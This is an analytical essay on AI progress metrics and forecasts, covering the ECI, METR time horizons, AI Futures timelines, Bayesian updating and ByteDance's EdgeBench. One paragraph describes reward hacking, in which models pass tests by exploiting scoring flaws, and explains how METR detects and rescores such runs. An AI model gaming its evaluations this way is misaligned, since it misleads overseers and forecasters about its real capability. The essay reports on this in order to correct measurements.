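The ECI doesn't adjust for how much inference compute a model uses per answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3 points higher than GPT-5.5, or about two and a half months of progress at the current pace. Pro versions of OpenAI's models, which generally use more inference compute per answer, set five of the thirteen records on the reasoning line. OpenAI's score rose by 14 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, compared with 12 points a year from o1 to the standard GPT-5.5. The extra compute in Pro versions thus accounts for some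 of the measured pace, but most of it remains without them. Standard versions may also have been thinking for longer, so this comparison doesn't settle Ord's claim that recent gains come mostly from inference.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, with two harnesses on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. Someone who compared an older model's score on the standard harness with the 99.9% would mistake a change of software for progress in the model.

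METR's results have been less sensitive to the testing system. When METR moved its original tasks to a new one, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate, and the changes don't all favour newer models, so the move is unlikely to have created the trend.

Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for this with software and language models, has several people review the suspicious runs, and rescores them where necessary. Suppose a model completes half of all eight-hour tasks without cheating and passes another 10% by cheating. With the steepness at 1, counting the cheating as success would raise its horizon from 8 hours to about 12, or two months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If newer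 models find more flaws than older ones did, any cheating that the reviewers miss will also make the trend steeper.

### Gains where answers can be checked

Progress sped up most clearly on measures that consist largely of programming and mathematics problems. Software can check the answers to these problems, so evaluators like to use them and developers can train models on them. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the acceleration may be less general than its headline figures suggest.

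METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in ability at one moment. Testing whether judgment is improving more slowly would require giving the same tasks to several generations of models.

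The researcher Adam Hunt makes the stronger claim that models keep improving at programming and mathematics while their language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He blames reinforcement learning, which works best where rewards are clear. But The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that he is only about 40% confident.

The most quantitative criticism is Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses a rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, so the two measures roughly agree. But neither matches records of actual work. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, while the horizons inferred from the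 ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of the gap arises because METR's task times come from contractors who are new to each task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might work up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. In METR's studies, models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored by automatic tests.

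A constant gap wouldn't affect the growth rate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. This is the best evidence so far that progress on benchmarks overstates progress at work, but it covers only a few months, and the set of tasks wasn't fixed. Researchers who trust a new model more will probably give it harder and vaguer work, which would hold down its success rate even as the model improved.

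## Forecasts, their record, and how to read the next announcement

In 2024 and 2025, forecasters made several public predictions about pretraining and reasoning training. Few are easy to score, because developers keep the relevant figures private and some of the best-known predictions lacked a date or a unit.

### Epoch AI's projection of reasoning compute

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the frontier of total training compute within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might also slow.

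Epoch AI put frontier training compute above 10^26 FLOP. Its rough starting point was an earlier estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generated about 2 trillion tokens. The gap between that estimate and 10^26 FLOP is a factor of about 170, or 2.2 tenfold increases. At three to five months per tenfold increase, the gap would close in 7 to 11 months.

That starting point now looks much too high. DeepSeek's step counts imply about 32 billion tokens for its main run, a sixtieth of the estimate, which would put the compute near 10^22 FLOP. The frontier would then be four tenfold increases away, or 12 to 20 months. Epoch AI warned that R1 might be a poor guide to OpenAI's models. It also noted that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored impressively with less than 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, after training on reasoning written by o3-mini. A model's scores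 are therefore weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning it had.

The projection still did well for one developer, xAI, which claimed two months later to have run reinforcement learning at pretraining scale. Other large developers haven't published how they split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether or when they reached the same point.

Progress has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose from 147.1 for o3 in April 2025 to 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a rate of 13 points a year. It then rose to about 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September, a rate of 17 points a year. But this doesn't show that the reasoning behind the projection was wrong, because better pretraining could have made up for slower growth in reasoning training. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research considered whether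 progress would slow once reinforcement learning caught up with available compute, and guessed that a slowdown in compute would take two or three years to slow AI progress. If that is right, nobody can score this part of the projection before about 2028.

### Sutskever on the end of pretraining

In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining as we know it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. In 2025 he said the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

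His words could mean that better pretraining would stop improving models, or that developers would have to change what they train on. The evidence is now against the first reading, since Google attributed much of Gemini 3's improvement to pretraining and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026. The second reading was largely right, because many developers now add reasoning text late in pretraining. A forecast that no developer would report a lower loss on a fixed test after 2025 would have been easy to score, and it would have been wrong.

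The remark about an age of research is even harder to score. OpenAI attributes its falling loss to both long-term research and investment in compute, so people who expected either one to matter can claim to be right. Transformer itself says there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

In May 2025, Redwood Research asked, more usefully, whether returns from pretraining were mostly gone or only looked disappointing. They might have only looked that way because GPT-4.5 was perhaps the only model with a solid tenfold increase in effective compute, and it might not have had good reinforcement learning. The evidence from 2026 favours this second explanation.

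### How the AI Futures forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project is a research group that published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and regularly revises its forecasts. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the company that owns it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported large forecast revisions after only three months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

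Their main reasons came from measurements of released models, not announcements of new training methods. They switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks, added three new models, and lowered their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one year.

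In a simple extrapolation, Kokotajlo's faster doubling rate matters more than his lower requirement. Suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. Three years of work is then 12.6 doublings away, which takes 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces this to 44 months, so the faster doubling accounts for 19 of the 25 months saved. The group's model allows growth to speed up, so its dates differ. Some of the faster doubling came from METR's change of tasks, so part of the revision reflects a change in measurement rather than new progress.

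In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly and added two forecasting methods. One extrapolates company revenue. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that this factor minus one grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder, with uplift minus one doubling every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. His rough lower bound of 1.04 gives 2030. An uplift of 4, from an internal Anthropic survey, gives mid-2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

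The doubling-time estimates are also shaky. They rely partly on a rise from 1.25 to 4 between two Anthropic surveys, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. The forecasters acknowledge that employees probably overestimate the benefit.

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement between three independent groups would, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

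They also compare real events with AI 2027. In April, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August they estimated 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland remains more cautious. An earlier model of theirs predicted a similar milestone for December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain unknown errors. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

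The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so a slowdown imposed by governments wouldn't count against them. Brendan Halstead added that the model did not fully account for a rumoured "pretraining overhang", which might bring above-trend progress in 2026. OpenAI's loss figures, released on 22 November, fit that rumour, but the AI Futures Project had published no new timelines by 24 November.

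### What a trend already contains

In September 2025, Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argued that better reinforcement learning environments (the tasks a model practises on and the software that checks its work) had already driven much of the progress since late 2024, so further improvements were "already priced into the existing trend". Those improvements could drive much of the progress for another year or two without speeding it up. Some forecasters had instead expected reinforcement learning to produce a sudden jump once developers had better environments.

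The same argument applies to new methods in general. A long trend results from many past discoveries. A forecaster who extends it already assumes that researchers will keep making them, so they shouldn't add the full value of each new one to the forecast.

How much one announcement should raise a forecast depends on how uneven past progress was. Suppose an index has risen by an average of 10 points a year, 4 from more compute and 6 from new methods. If the 6 points came from an average of one big discovery a year, arriving at random, then 37% of years would have had no discovery and a rise of only 4 points, while 18% would have had two discoveries and a rise of 16. News of a big discovery should then raise this year's forecast by almost 6 points. But if the 6 points came from a dozen small discoveries a year, each worth half a point, progress would look smooth, and news of one should raise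 the forecast by only half a point.

Forecasters have more reason to ignore announcements when the past trend is smoother. The case for ignoring them is weaker with reasoning models, because o1-preview alone raised the best score on Epoch AI's index by almost 6 points.

The main counterargument is that Epoch AI measured faster progress since 2024. A forecaster who dismissed reasoning models in April 2024 and extended the old trend of 8.3 index points a year would have been about 14 points too low two years later, if the new pace of 15.5 points a year held. That gap is nearly a year of progress at the new pace.

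*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* accepts that reasoning models probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the trend. It counts perhaps two massive breaks in the trend in about twenty years: deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and, less certainly, large-scale pretraining, starting with GPT-1. Smaller accelerations are presumably more common, and they still matter for forecasts of the next two years.

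So forecasters who accept the argument about trends still have to choose which trend to extend. Those who use only data since 2024 are assuming that the gains from scaling up reasoning training will continue or that something else will replace them, while those who use a longer period are assuming that the gains will partly fade.

### Level shifts and slope changes in numbers

Suppose an index stands at 140 and is rising by 10 points a year when a developer introduces a new method. A level shift would add 6 points at once and leave the pace unchanged, while a slope change would add nothing at first but raise the pace to 14 points a year.

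| Years since the new method | No effect | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 146 | 140 |
| 1 | 150 | 156 | 154 |
| 1.5 | 155 | 161 | 161 |
| 3 | 170 | 176 | 182 |
| 5 | 190 | 196 | 210 |

The level shift looks better for the first 18 months, but it brings every later milestone forward by the same seven months. With the slope change, the time saved keeps growing, so the index is ten months early in reaching 170 and seventeen months early in reaching 190.

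A temporary acceleration can easily look like a slope change. If the pace rises to 14 points for 18 months and then returns to 10, the index follows the slope-change column first and then the level-shift column. Rapid scaling from a low base could produce this pattern. While the faster pace lasts, forecasters can't tell from the scores whether it is temporary, but they may get a warning from the share of compute that the method already uses.

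### Six questions for an announcement

1. What do the axes show, and do they have units? Training compute, answer length and hours of work support different claims.
2. What share of total compute did the method use at the start? A method that starts with a small share can grow cheaply for a while, but one that starts at half can't.
3. Did the base model change too? The cleanest evidence compares the same base model with and without the new method, at equal compute.
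4. Did the curve predict runs that the researchers had left out of the fit? The prediction is more impressive if the curve was still steep when they made it and if it covers a large increase in compute.
5. How much does each task cost at the advertised score? A score that takes 100 attempts per problem may be worth little this year and a lot once prices fall.
6. Who has replicated the result? A second company with a different base model is better evidence than a second chart from the same company.

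If the announcement answers none of these questions, a forecaster has learned mainly that the developer thinks the method is worth promoting.

### One update, step by step

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far new evidence should change a forecast. They multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

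Suppose a developer announces a new kind of training. The forecaster's prior is 10% that it will produce a slope change, 30% that it will produce a level shift, and 60% that it will only help continue the existing trend. The developer publishes a smooth rising curve without units. Such a curve is likely under every hypothesis, because developers mostly announce methods that look good. Later, an outside group tests whether the curve predicts a run with ten times as much compute, and it does. The numbers are illustrative.

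| | Slope change | Level shift | Trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of such a curve | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Probability after the curve | 13% | 35% | 52% |
| Chance of passing the outside test | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Probability after passing | 39% | 35% | 26% |

For the first update, the products are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.36, which add up to 0.69. Dividing each by 0.69 gives the probabilities in the third row.

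To turn these probabilities into a forecast, suppose that within two years a slope change would add 10 index points to the trend and a level shift would add 4. The expected addition is then 2.2 points before the announcement, 2.7 after the curve and 5.3 after the successful outside test. At a pace of 14 points a year, the curve raises the forecast by about two weeks of progress and the test raises it by about ten more. If the method had failed the test, the expected addition would have fallen to 2.0 points, slightly below the initial 2.2.

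Multiplying in this way assumes that each piece of evidence is new. Five charts from the same training run shouldn't count as five updates.

### ByteDance's scaling law for agents

In July 2026, ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, claimed to have found a scaling law for AI agents that learn from their environment. The Thai news site MGR Online, crediting the South China Morning Post, reported that agents can double their learning speed every three months through long interaction with real-world environments. The ByteDance paper, *EdgeBench*, makes two separate claims. Neither is that an agent left to work for three months would learn twice as fast by the end, as the news report's wording suggests.

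One claim is about progress within a single run. The researchers built 134 tasks in science, programming, optimisation, professional work, mathematics and games, and gave five models at least 12 hours on each. An agent works in its own copy of the task, submits solutions to a separate judge with hidden tests, and uses the feedback to improve them. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100, although only 27 of its 224 submissions made a meaningful improvement.

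Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely follows the S-shaped formula that Khatri and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, with a starting score of zero and hours of work in place of training compute. The models' parameters stay fixed, and what an agent learns is in its notes, its files and the text it can still see. The curve therefore measures a use of inference compute, not a new kind of training.

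| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Opus 4.8 reached about three quarters of its 12-hour score in the first two hours. Doubling its time from two hours to four added 6.7 points, and doubling it again added 4.1. So the law mostly describes how returns diminish over a day's work.

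The researchers tested the curve's predictions by fitting it to the first 6.5 hours and forecasting the rest. The typical error was below 1 point for every model. But the models gained only 2 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so a forecast of no further progress would also have been fairly close. The formula also fit longer runs of 28 and 72 hours well, although the 72-hour runs covered only 18 tasks and two models.

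The average fit has an R² of 0.998, which is less impressive than it sounds because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging over 134 tasks smooths out the jumps. Three other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39. *EdgeBench* also derives its formula from a theory in which each solved part of a task helps to unlock others. Progress is then fastest when half the parts are solved, because many solved parts are available to build on and many remain to unlock. However, the theory has to assume that time is measured on a logarithmic scale, and the researchers acknowledge that bottlenecks within a task could break the pattern.

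The best evidence that the agents learn from experience is a comparison on 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, while the best of six fresh two-hour attempts scored 36.1. Accumulated experience therefore raised the score about 7 points more than repeated attempts did.

The three-month figure comes from a different experiment, which compares successive models. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which all the models start with similar scores, around 7 points, and defined learning speed as the points gained in two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Those two models alone imply a doubling every 74 days, while a line fitted to the leading models gives roughly three months. ByteDance's own *EdgeBench* announcement is worded more cautiously than the headline, and says that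 learning speed "appears to double" across model generations.

The base model, the reasoning training and often the context window (how much text a model can take into account) changed between those releases, so forecasters can't identify the cause from the trend. The context window alone can matter a lot. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one. Measuring by elapsed time also favours models that run on faster servers, although the researchers found that newer models improved mainly because a larger share of their submissions counted. The main results are in hours, so they don't show whether the cost per task rose or fell.

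In *Avalon-M1*, an outside group, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), ran their own model on 49 of the benchmark's public tasks, leaving out some with faults or loopholes in the scoring. They fitted the same formula to a single agent and to teams of agents. The single agent reached half its ceiling in about 18 minutes. Teams with two or four hired agents ended slightly ahead of it, and teams with eight ended slightly behind. This shows that the formula conveniently describes another model's progress, but they did not use it to forecast unseen hours. They also did not test the three-month doubling, which would require several generations of models.

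A doubling time of about three months is also close to the 89 days METR estimated in January for the time horizons of models released since 2024. The two measures probably reflect much of the same progress, so a forecaster who already extends METR's trend should change their forecast very little because of ByteDance's result, and shouldn't add a second exponential to it.

Learning speed measured this way also can't keep doubling for long, because a model that starts at 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93. If GPT-5.5 gained 20 points in two hours, an invented figure, its successors could double that gain only about twice, which would take until about November 2026 at one doubling every three months. After that, ByteDance would need harder tasks or a different definition of learning speed to continue the trend.
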